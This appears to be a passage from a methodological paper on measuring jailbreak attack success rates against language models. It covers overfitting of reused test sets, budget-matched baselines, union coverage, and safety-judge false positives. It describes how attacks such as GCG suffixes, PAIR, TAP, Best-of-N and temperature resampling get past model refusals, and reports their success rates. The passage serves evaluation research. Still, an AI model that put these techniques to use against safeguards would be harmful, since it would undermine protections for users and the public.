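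Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have protected the evaluator, who ran 101 attacks. If all 101 had been fixed in advance, the union bound would have kept every error below 20 points with 95% probability, but the vote's error is 29 points on average. Ullman points out in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this kind of overfitting requires no malice or mistake and happens even to analysts who correctly control for multiple comparisons.

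The evaluator also needed very little adaptivity. All of the rules could have been ready before the first test, and only the final vote depended on the scores. Rounding the scores would not have helped much, since the evaluator used only whether each score was above or below 50%. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, mainly limits how often competitors can submit, and to some extent how precise the published scores are. Limiting submissions works better against a vote like this because it directly reduces k.

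The 79% is wrong as a forecast for an attack that gets one attempt per request. An attacker who tried both templates on every request would succeed on all of them, and could correctly report an any-of-2 success rate of 100%.

### Differential privacy

The evaluator in this example could overfit because each score contained a little information about the test requests. Several guarantees for adaptive testing work by limiting that information.

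Differential privacy comes from research on how to publish statistics about people without revealing any one person's data. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in a single item, and any set O of possible outputs,

P[ M(S) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(S′) ∈ O ] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for instance, replacing one request can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. The usual method is to add random noise to each score before the evaluator sees it.

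Two properties make the definition useful for adaptive testing. First, anything the evaluator computes from private outputs is also private, so the guarantee holds however the evaluator uses the scores to write the next attack. Second, privacy weakens at a known rate. If each step has privacy parameter ε, the total after k steps is at most kε, or roughly ε√k if ε is small and the evaluator accepts a slightly larger δ.

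Dwork and colleagues proved that private procedures can't overfit much. Suppose a procedure with δ = 0 uses n independently drawn requests to choose an attack. Then

P[ |ASR − true success rate| > ε ] ≤ 6 exp(−ε²n).

For 100 requests and ε = 0.22, the right-hand side is about 5%, so the chosen attack's ASR on the test set is within 22 points of its true rate with about 95% probability. For an attack chosen before the test, the margin is 14 points.

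One version of the proof uses Bayes' rule. Seeing the procedure's output changes the probability of each possible test set by the factor

P[output given this test set] / P[output].

Under differential privacy, changing one request changes the numerator only slightly. For most test sets the factor is therefore not far above 1, and the test set remains almost as good as a fresh sample even after the evaluator has used it to choose an attack.

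The evaluator also needs the noisy scores to be accurate. Bassily and colleagues proved that if the answers are private and close to the averages on the test set, they are also close to the population averages. Their proof also reduced the number of data points needed. The table gives the test set size each method needs to answer k queries with error τ. It leaves out constants and, in the two rows from Bassily and colleagues, some logarithmic factors. |X| is the number of possible requests.

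| Method | Requests needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, fixed list | ln k / τ² | No query depends on an earlier answer |
| Exact scores, adaptive | k / τ² | None |
| Separate requests for each query | k ln k / τ² | The evaluator knows k in advance |
| Noisy scores (Dwork and colleagues) | √k (ln k)^1.5 / τ^2.5 | The evaluator sees only noisy scores |
| Noisy scores (Bassily and colleagues) | √k / τ² | The same |
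| Detecting overfitting between batches (Dwork and colleagues) | r ln k / τ² | The queries come in at most r batches |
| Slow algorithm (Bassily and colleagues) | √(ln \|X\|) · ln k / τ³ | Running time grows with \|X\| |

The batch method suits a common way of working. A team that tests 36 templates, studies the scores and then writes 36 more has used only two batches, however many templates each contains. The algorithm keeps several separate samples and moves on to the next when it detects that answers based on the current one have started to be wrong. It works even if no one specifies where one batch ends and another begins.

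For jailbreak test sets, however, the savings from noise are hard to use. According to Smith, the noise added to each score must have a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n. For 36 scores on 100 requests, this is about 24 points, ignoring constants, so the team could hardly tell an attack with a 40% success rate from one with a 60% success rate. On 10,000 requests, the noise would be about 2.4 points. The slow algorithm can handle far more queries, but its running time is at least proportional to |X|. Even if every request were only 20 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, |X| would be about 10^90.

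A more basic obstacle is that the method requires evaluators to see the test set only through the private algorithm. Organisers of a machine learning competition can arrange this by withholding the correct labels. For jailbreaks, the equivalent of a label is whether a given attack works on a given request, which anyone with access to the target model can find out. The four older test sets are public, so nobody can force their users to look only at noisy scores.

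### Description length and max-information

A search with few possible outcomes can have a guarantee without added noise. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) start from the fact that, for any attack chosen in advance, the chance of a large error is at most β. If the search can end in only N attacks, the chance that it ends in one with a large error is at most Nβ. If b bits are enough to identify the final attack, N is at most 2^b, so the chance is at most 2^b · β.

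This is the union bound again, with every possible final attack on the list. The bound on selection bias from the previous section carries over in the same way:

selection bias ≤ √( b ln 2 / 2n ).

In the voting example, each rule contributes one bit, which records whether the evaluator reverses it. With 100 rules and 100 requests, the bound is 59 points, about twice the actual bias of 29, but it scales correctly with k and n.

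Description length and differential privacy limit different things. A single bit of output can violate differential privacy if it depends entirely on one request, and a private algorithm can produce very long outputs. Dwork and colleagues connect the two through max-information. The max-information between a test set S and an output Y is at most b bits if, for every possible test set s and output y,

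P[ S = s given Y = y ] ≤ 2^b · P[ S = s ].

This means that seeing the output makes no test set more than 2^b times as likely as it was before. If an error has probability at most β for every fixed output, it has probability at most 2^b · β when the output depends on the test set. An approximate version of the definition allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability.

An output of b bits has approximate max-information of at most b + log₂(1/β′), where β′ is the extra failure probability. An algorithm with privacy parameter ε and δ = 0, run on n requests, has max-information of at most 1.44εn bits, whatever the distribution of the data. For ε = 0.1 and 100 requests, this bound is about 14 bits. It falls to about 3 bits if the requests are independent draws and β′ is 1%. Bounds that hold for any distribution add up from step to step, so a team could combine noisy scores with short yes-or-no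 answers and keep a running total.

The earlier bound of √( I / 2n ) used mutual information, and a bound on mutual information limits the average bias. Max-information is never smaller than mutual information, and a bound on it also limits the chance of a large error.

The guarantees differ in what they assume:

- With δ = 0, differential privacy protects any kind of conclusion, and a weaker form of the guarantee survives even if the data are not independent draws.
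- With δ > 0, it needs less noise for a long series of queries, but the results cover a narrower class. Dwork and colleagues proved them for averages over independent draws, and Bassily and colleagues for any quantity that one data point can change by at most 1/n.
- Description length requires no noise, and the step from β to 2^b · β holds for any distribution. But β itself has to come from somewhere, and Hoeffding's inequality supplies it only for independent draws.

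None of the standard jailbreak sets is a random sample of harmful requests, so even if a guarantee's other conditions held, it would apply only to an idealised population.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Adding noise allows accurate answers to about n² adaptive queries. At k = n², Smith's noise level of k^(1/4)/√n reaches 1, which is the whole range of possible success rates. Could a better method answer more queries accurately without an enormous running time?

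Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, and Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that any efficient algorithm working from n data points will give a badly wrong answer to some analyst who asks more than about n² adaptive queries. The proofs rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. The analyst in these proofs knows the true distribution of the data and chooses queries that defeat the algorithm.

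Steinke and Ullman built their proof on fingerprinting codes, which publishers can use to trace pirated copies back to the buyers who leaked them. In the proof, an analyst asks questions whose accurate answers gradually reveal which items are in the data set. An analyst who knows enough of these items can easily ask a question on which they differ sharply from the population.

Smith also describes a limit that needs no cryptographic assumption. If the number of possible data points is large enough, every algorithm, however slow, has an error of at least order √k / n for some population and some analyst. This limit is still well below the k^(1/4)/√n error that adding noise achieves.

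A jailbreak developer doesn't know the distribution of all harmful requests and isn't trying to defeat the scoring system. For a set of 100 requests, n² is 10,000 queries, which is far more than a person would write by hand, although an automated search could reach it. The hardness results rule out an efficient method that is safe for every possible analyst, but they allow methods with a narrower purpose. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, for example, avoids them by reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

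### Counting the bits in a jailbreak search

Description length is the easiest of these guarantees to apply to published attacks, because it requires only a count of the attacks that the search could have produced. Suppose the attack is a suffix of 20 tokens, and a program chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000. Each token takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so the suffix takes about 300. On 100 requests, the bound on selection bias is

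√( 300 × 0.693 / 200 ) ≈ 1.02,

or 102 points. Since no success rate can be off by more than 100 points, the bound conveys nothing. The table compares the suffix with two smaller searches.

| What the search chooses | Bits | Bound on 100 requests | Bound on 410 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 36 templates | 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| One of 36 templates for each of 11 hazard categories | 57 | 44 points | 22 points |
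| A 20-token suffix | 300 | No limit | 50 points |

To bring the bound for the suffix down to 10 points, the test set would need more than 10,000 requests.

The prompt's length doesn't matter. A 500-word template counts as about 5 bits if the team picked it from a list of 36 that it wrote before looking at the test requests. The same template could count as thousands of bits if the team revised it sentence by sentence in response to failures.

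For a search with no fixed list, the team can count the bits of feedback instead. One ASR on 100 requests has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits. Before writing version 36, a team has seen 35 scores, or up to 233 bits, which gives a bound of 90 points. If someone else ran the tests and told the team only whether each version had beaten the best so far, the total would be at most 35 bits and the bound 35 points. These bounds hold only if the team learns nothing else about the test set, so they don't apply to a team that reads the requests and responses.

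Most jailbreak developers see the result on every request, which reveals far more than a single score. A list of successes and failures on 100 requests carries up to 100 bits. In the example with templates A and B, the evaluator needed 100 scores to reach 79%, but with a result for each request, one run is enough. The evaluator runs template A, notes where it failed, and writes a rule that uses B on those requests and A on everything else. This rule scores 100% on the test set and 50% on new requests.

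Using results for each hazard category to choose templates creates a milder form of the same problem. MLCommons v1.0 has 24 requests in each of 11 categories. Suppose a team has 36 templates, each with a true success rate of 50%, and their scores are independent. If the team picks the template with the best overall score, that score will be about 6.5 points too high on average. If it picks the best template separately for each category, every choice depends on only 24 requests, and the overstatement rises to about 22 points. Choosing templates by category is a reasonable way to design an attack and may work better, but the team would need new requests to find out.

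### Worst cases and actual searches

These bounds are worst cases under the stated conditions, so they don't show how much a particular search overstates its result. The 102-point bound for a 20-token suffix means only that counting bits is not enough to rule out a large error. If a suffix truly works on 90% of requests, its reported rate can be at most 10 points too high.

Even for a fixed list, the bound on selection bias can be far above the actual bias. In the published grid of 36 bijection-learning settings, the bias was about 2 points, while the bound was 13.

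The table gives a rough comparison for adaptive searches. It shows the overstatement from the previous section's self-improvement loops after 19 generations and from a majority vote built from 19 scores.

| Test items | Overstatement in the loops | Overstatement by the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.8 points | 31 points |
| 64 | 6.1 points | 17 points |
| 256 | 1.8 points | 9 points |

The loops had at least one score per generation to learn from, yet they overfitted only a fifth to about a third as much as the vote. The voting example had no real pattern to find, and the procedure used every score to fit the test set more closely. By contrast, a developer who keeps the changes that raise the score will keep some that also help on new requests.

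## When is tuning on a test request simply the attack?

Someone who wants a model to write a phishing email doesn't care whether the same prompt would also produce bomb-making instructions. They reword the prompt after each refusal until the model writes the email. A security researcher could therefore object that an evaluator who tunes prompts on a test request is only doing what a real attacker would do, and that it is wrong to treat this tuning as a statistical error, as the theory of adaptive testing does.

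The objection holds for some of the claims that evaluators make and fails for others.

### Robustness as a worst-case property

The security argument predates jailbreaks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made it in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for adversarial examples, which are inputs (often slightly altered images) designed to make a model err. They call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack can get past it. Researchers therefore have to look for the strongest attack rather than a typical one. They recommend that evaluators assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time it takes to develop the best attack.

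Random testing is a poor substitute for an attacker who searches deliberately for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but a deliberate attacker may still find it.

One successful attack is enough to show, without any statistics, that a model can produce what a request asked for, provided someone checks that the response contains it. This holds however many prompts the attacker tried first. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates. A failed attack proves little, because a better one might have worked.

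Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They chose an attack to suit each of 12 defences, most of which failed on over 90% of tests. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power and checked the successes by hand. They think testing can never prove a defence robust, and at best can "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They warn that their success rates may not be comparable between defences, because there was no common test procedure and they followed the one in each defence's original paper.

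Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designed it to beat a particular defence. Such an attack isn't necessarily adaptive in the statistical sense, which requires that some test depend on an earlier result. For example, an attacker could write it from the defence's published description and score it only once.

Carlini and colleagues define worst-case robustness by taking the greatest harm an attacker can do on each input and averaging it over the population of inputs. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is

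worst-case success rate = E[ max over prompts p of s(R, p) ],

where R is a random harmful request and s(R, p) is 1 if prompt p gets the model to do what R asks, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different prompt for every request after studying it. But the average still runs over a whole population of requests, of which an evaluator sees only a sample. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical proofs of robustness, which generally cover a specific set of examples and guarantee nothing about any others.

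The same measured rate can therefore overestimate how often a template will work on new requests and underestimate the worst-case rate. The best of the example team's 36 templates scored 61%, but if all 36 were equally good, it would work on only about 50% of new requests. The 61% is probably also below the worst-case rate, because an attacker who could use other prompts as well would break more requests.

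When a model samples its words at random, almost any response has some tiny probability, so an attacker with unlimited attempts might eventually break nearly every request on nearly every model. The worst-case rate would then be close to 100% for nearly all of them and couldn't show which is safer. To compare models or attacks, evaluators have to limit the number of attempts.

### Five claims

Whether reusing the test requests causes bias depends on what the evaluator claims. The table sorts the common claims, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

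| Claim | Does tuning on the test requests bias it? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can break this request | No | One verified success |
| A search with this budget breaks this share of requests | Searching on each request does not. Tuning the design of the search across the requests does. | A design fixed before the test, and a stated budget |
| This fixed template works on new requests | Yes | Requests that had no influence on the template |
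| This method beats that one | Yes, especially if only one method's developers tuned it on these requests | New requests or equal tuning, and equal budgets |
| Model A is safer than model B | Yes, if the evaluator tuned the attack on only one of them | The same effort against both models |

The theory of selection bias applies most directly to the third claim, which concerns universal attacks. A universal attack uses one fixed template or suffix for many requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers use "Top-1" for both the score of the best universal template and the share of requests on which at least one template works. The first has selection bias if the researchers used the test requests to pick the template. The second is a per-request rate that allows a different prompt for each request.

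### Searching on one request and tuning across many

Suppose that an evaluator fixes a search procedure h and a budget before seeing the test requests. Let s_h(R) be 1 if the search finds a successful prompt for request R within the budget, and 0 otherwise. Then

true success rate of the search = E[ s_h(R) ].

The result on each test request depends on that request and on h, but not on any other request. The average result over a random sample of requests is therefore an unbiased estimate, however extensive the search on each one.

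GCG, the suffix search from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, is an extreme example. According to Nasr and colleagues, it uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find one 20-token suffix. Running it separately on 100 requests produces 100 suffixes, which take about 30,000 bits to describe. The evaluator is measuring the search procedure, so those bits don't belong in the error bound, which they would make absurdly large. If the test requests had no influence on the procedure, the number of bits to count is zero.

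Mazeika and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that finds one suffix for many requests at once. If an evaluator scores that suffix on the same requests, the score can far overestimate how well it will work on new ones. The two versions use nearly the same program, but only the multi-request version carries information from one test request to another.

Tuning the design of the search brings selection bias back. A search that makes 20 independent attempts on each request, each with a 5% chance of success, should break 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of requests, including new ones. Suppose a team tries 36 designs with different instructions or stopping rules on the same 100 requests, and all of them have a true rate of 64%. If their scores are independent, the best will score about 74% on average. The successes behind the 74% are all real, but the team should expect the winning design to break 64%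 of new requests.

Researchers can also adjust the attack's design by hand for each request. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a method tuned this way is no longer automated. Its successes still prove that jailbreaks exist for those requests, but the success rate partly measures the researchers' skill and patience. To give the rate a clear meaning, they would have to treat themselves as part of the attack and spend the same effort on every request.

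Image research offers an example of how to separate the two kinds of tuning. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into one called AutoAttack, which runs all four against each image and counts the worst result. AutoAttack uses the same settings for all data sets and models, so evaluators can search thoroughly on each image with no settings to tune on the test set.

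The separation is less clear for attacks that learn as they go. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent systems that reuse attack skills from one request on the next. In a single pass through randomly ordered requests, each result is still fair, because the system has learned only from other requests. If the developers then rerun the finished system on the same requests, it has already learned from each of them, so its score may overestimate its success on new requests.

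### 392 attempts against one

Comparisons between attacks can go wrong even if nobody tunes anything on the test requests. Chouldechova and colleagues analysed a comparison from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which proposed an attack called generation exploitation. The attacker sends the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely. On Llama 2 13B Chat, this attack had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, and Huang and colleagues concluded that theirs was more effective.

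The two attacks had very different numbers of chances to succeed:

- For generation exploitation, the researchers sampled 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge decided whether it was a success.
- For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search, generated one response to the final prompt and gave it to the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge to pick a response lowered the success rate only modestly. The 89% is therefore roughly the rate of at least one success in 392 responses, while the 31% is the rate for a single attempt. By the any-of-K formula, a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. Much of the 58-point gap could therefore come from the number of attempts.

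The 89% and 31% figures are reasonable estimates of two different quantities, so a new sample of requests would not make them comparable. If the researchers repeated both procedures on new requests of the same kind, they should get about the same figures again, and a larger sample would only make each estimate more precise. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG also succeeds if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps works.

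They then tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, by sampling 49 responses at every setting for each of the same 100 requests. On the 13B model, the one-attempt success rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others. The average hardly changed, but even a small chance per attempt can produce a success within 49 attempts. On the smaller 7B model, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings can make some difference of their own.

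### Resampling as a baseline

If extra attempts alone can raise the success rate this much, an attack that gets many attempts should be compared with the plain request given the same number. Researchers have often given the plain request only one attempt. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models with about 50 attempts per request, but measured the plain request's success rate from a single response. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

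Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model unchanged and sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported a one-attempt baseline of 31%.

The best jailbreak's five-point lead over asking repeatedly is uncertain because the two teams used different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the weaker jailbreaks added anything to 50 attempts.

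Nguyen and colleagues used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8 when they sampled 100 responses to each plain request from Llama 2 7B. The success rate was 50% using the judge with the StrongREJECT instructions. The best of the eight jailbreaks in their main test scored 30% on the same model and requests. This comparison favours the plain requests, because the jailbreaks had far fewer responses to choose from. The success rate for plain requests also depends heavily on the judge. It was 80% with another classifier and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

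Both teams recommend giving the plain request the same number of attempts as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend matching the generation settings and reporting a one-attempt baseline. The difference between the attack and the matched baseline shows how much the attacker gains by changing the prompt.

### Two methods at the same budget

Equal budgets make a comparison fair, but the winner can depend on the budget. He and colleagues allowed each of 11 attacks the same maximum number of responses from the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared TAP, in which a second language model explores a tree of possible prompts, with Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered versions of the request.

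| Responses allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

With 200 requests, the 17-point lead at 5 responses is about 3.5 standard errors if the two scores are independent. The 4.5-point lead at 100 responses is just under two standard errors, so the reversal is less certain than it looks. The 200 requests include 40 that HarmBench reserves for tuning, so developers who followed its rules could still have tuned their attacks on a fifth of the requests.

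If the reversal is real, TAP is better for an attacker who can send only a few prompts, and Best-of-N is better for one who can send many. A developer who sees both results before choosing a budget can pick the budget that favours their own method, which is another forking path. He et al. avoid this by reporting the success rate at every budget up to 100.

It also matters what the budget counts. He et al. count responses from the target model because every attack needs them and because companies can limit access or ban accounts. ReNeLLM, another attack in their test, succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests across five models, using about four target responses per request. But it also makes many calls to a second model that rewrites the prompts, so it would look less efficient if the budget included those calls.

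Attacks that span a whole conversation raise the same problem. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares such attacks under their original budgets, with up to 50 interactions, and under a tighter limit. The success rates of Crescendo and FITD were comparatively stable, but those of other attacks depended strongly on the budget, so they partly measure how much searching the attacker could do.

If two teams each try 36 comparable designs on the test requests, both scores will be too high by similar amounts, and the difference between them will be roughly right. But if one team tunes more than the other, equal budgets won't remove the resulting bias.

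### Two models under the same attack

A comparison between models can have the same bias. Suppose that each of 36 templates works on half of all requests for both model A and model B. An evaluator picks the template that does best on model B with 100 test requests, then runs it on both models with the same requests. If a template's sampling errors on the two models are independent, its success rate will be about 61% on B and 50% on A, so A will look about 11 points safer even though the two models are equally safe.

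Picking the best template separately for each model would raise both scores to about 61%, and the biases would cancel in the comparison. Security researchers have another reason to tune separately. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is the strongest against every model, so a real attacker would adapt to the model they faced. An evaluator who tunes against only one model tests the other with a weaker attack.

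Even when attacks on two equally safe models are tuned equally and tested on new requests, the judge's errors can make the measured success rates differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% for both models, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. But it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first model and misses more successes on the second, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, respectively.

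### Union coverage

An attacker with several templates doesn't have to settle on one. The share of requests that at least one variant breaks is the union coverage. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended this measure for image attacks under the name "attack bundling". Let s_v(R) be 1 if variant v breaks request R, and 0 otherwise. The two ways of summarising the same results are

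best single variant = max over v of the average of s_v(R)

union coverage = average of the max over v of s_v(R).

The best single variant's success rate can be far below the union coverage, which is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks. If each of 100 variants breaks a different one of 100 requests, the best single variant scores 1% and the union coverage is 100%.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured both on 100 HarmBench requests. The PAIR rows cover its three templates after three rounds of rewriting, and the bijection learning rows cover the grid of 36 settings.

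| Attack | Target model | Average variant | Best variant | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 59% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 67% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The last three columns describe different attackers. The first picks a variant at random, the second always uses the one that did best in the test, and the third tries them all on every request. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, their success rates are 59%, 69% and 88%.

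The 88% union coverage has no selection bias if the researchers fixed the list of variants beforehand, even though it is the highest of the three numbers. Whether any variant on the list breaks a request depends only on that request, so the union coverage is an ordinary average, with a standard error of about 3 points. The best variant's score has selection bias, but the bias is well under a point if the true gap to the runner-up is near the measured 14 points.

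This changes if the team keeps adding variants after seeing which requests have survived. On Llama-3.1-8B, 57 of the 100 requests survived all 36 settings. A team could study those 57 and write new variants for each until it had broken them all. Each success would be genuine, but the longer list would probably break a smaller share of new requests, because the team wrote the extra variants for those 57.

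Some of the gain from a union may also come from making more attempts. If the model samples its responses at random, trying 36 variants gives 36 chances for an unusual response, so the matching baseline is 36 responses to the plain request.

Choosing the variant for each request with hindsight is legitimate only if the attacker can do the same. Goodfellow's condition is that the attacker is free to run several attacks against the same input and can tell which of them worked best. He lists several cases in which this fails or becomes harder:

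- The attacker can't observe the model's output before committing to one input.
- The company bans accounts that seem to be trying out attacks. Attackers with their own copy of the model can avoid this by testing on the copy first.
- The attacker has too little time, for example because they learn the starting input only at the last moment.
- The model responds at random, so an input that worked once may fail the next time. The attacker can compensate by testing each input several times and using the one with the best average.

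An attacker who has all three PAIR templates but only one attempt can't reach 88% on Mistral-7B without knowing in advance which template suits each request. The test shows this only afterwards, so unless the attacker can predict it, the best they can do is use the strongest template every time.

Recognising success is also harder for jailbreaks than for images. An attacker can see at once that an image classifier's label is wrong, but someone asking a model for dangerous instructions may be asking because they don't know the answer, and may be unable to tell instructions that work from ones that merely sound convincing. In the evaluation, the judge picks the successful response from 36 candidates. A real attacker would have to do this alone or with a scoring model like the one Huang and colleagues used.

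## Can an attack overfit the judge or a lucky response?

Testing an attack on new requests will show whether it was overfitted to the original list, but won't reveal two other kinds of overfitting. An attack may score well because it produces responses that the judge wrongly accepts, and the same judge will accept such responses to new requests too. An attack may also succeed by chance, because the target model chooses its words partly at random. If the evaluator keeps the first successful response as the result, a lucky response counts as a full success, even on new requests.

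### How retries multiply a judge's mistakes

With one response per request, a fairly accurate judge does limited damage. Chouldechova and colleagues give the average result as

reported ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of failures that it accepts. If the attack never works and the FPR is 2.3%, the reported ASR averages 2.3%.

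Retries change this. Take a request that the model never really answers, and let f be the chance that the judge wrongly accepts any one response. If the errors are independent, the any-of-K formula gives the chance of at least one recorded success as

1 − (1 − f)^K.

If the judge's false positive rate f is 2.3%, a figure from the research organisation FAR.AI's validation of its own judges, the chance of at least one false positive in 40 failed attempts is 1 − 0.977^40, or 61%. An attack that really breaks 20% of requests within 40 attempts would then have a reported ASR of about 68%, even if the judge never missed a real success.

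| False-positive rate per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 40 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 61% | 90% |

To keep the chance of a false success below 5%, a judge can wrongly accept at most about one response in 800 if the attacker gets 40 attempts, and one in 195,000 if the attacker gets 10,000. Hughes, Price and colleagues (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024) allowed 10,000 attempts and reviewed every flagged response by hand. This removed the false successes but biased the success rate downward, because the search stopped when the judge accepted a response. If the reviewers then rejected that response, the request counted as unbroken even though the attack had attempts left. They attribute the apparent ceiling on the success rate against two of the models they tested to this early stopping.

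### Eight attacks under three judges

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the results with a check for refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives averages over the three models.

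| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages was the best of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the worst under the third. The judges may define success differently, but some responses only translated the request back into English, which would not help an attacker under any sensible definition.

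In the same study, none of the three judges recorded a success when Llama 2 answered each unchanged request once. With 100 answers per request, the success rates they recorded rose to 100%, 80% and 50%. Some of the accepted responses were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. If 5% of responses contain none of the listed refusal phrases, 100 tries will produce at least one such response for over 99% of requests. The informal reading by hand found a 42% success rate, so probably most of the successes in the 50% rate are genuine and more than half of those in the 100% rate are not.

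The models were small, the researchers ran the full experiment only once, and they hadn't checked the third judge against human labels. That judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. On Vicuna, persuasion scored 100% with this judge and 18% with the classifier. The judge may have favoured responses to its own prompts, or the classifier may have missed real successes. PAIR scored poorly with the judge that had guided its search, so using the same judge for search and scoring doesn't always produce a high score.

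### Where the errors fall

The 61% figure is correct only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead wrongly accepted every response to 2.3% of requests and made no mistakes on the others, its error rate per response would be the same, but after 40 attempts it would have recorded false successes on only 2.3% of requests. For a given average error rate, errors that cluster on certain requests produce false successes on fewer requests than independent errors do, unless the attack steers towards them.

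A false success changes nothing if the attack really breaks the same request on another attempt, so false successes do the most harm on requests that the attack can hardly break at all. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that almost all of one judge's recorded successes on such requests were false.

Biroli ran a form of Best-of-N on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests. Two judges scored the four million responses. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand in a blind audit, leaving out 37 that were unclear.

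| Judges' verdicts | Responses | Harmful in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite accepted, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite accepted, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench accepted | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Both rejected | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Weighted by group size, 14% of Granite's recorded successes were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% of HarmBench's (70% to 86%). On the 20 hardest requests, Granite wrongly accepted about 1.4% of responses. At that rate, 100 attempts on one of these requests have a 76% chance of producing at least one false success.

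HarmBench, the stricter judge, made the opposite mistake of rejecting harmful responses. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge accepted, Granite accepted 85% and HarmBench only 30%. The last row of the table suggests that both judges missed about 120,000 more (3% of 3.8 million), roughly four times as many harmful responses as they accepted between them. Taken at face value, the audit puts the share of harmful responses at 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4%. Granite would then be nearly right about the average, though wrong about most of the responses it accepted. But the last row's estimate rests on three responses, and its interval runs from 1% to 9%.

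The 14% is not a general error rate for Granite. The audit covers one small model and one attack, which added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text. Biroli cut off every response after 96 tokens and counted partial or degraded help as harmful.

A larger audit also found many false successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five attacks. A StrongREJECT judge had accepted all of these responses as successful attacks, but the human labellers rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The labellers counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work, so factual errors don't explain the low share.

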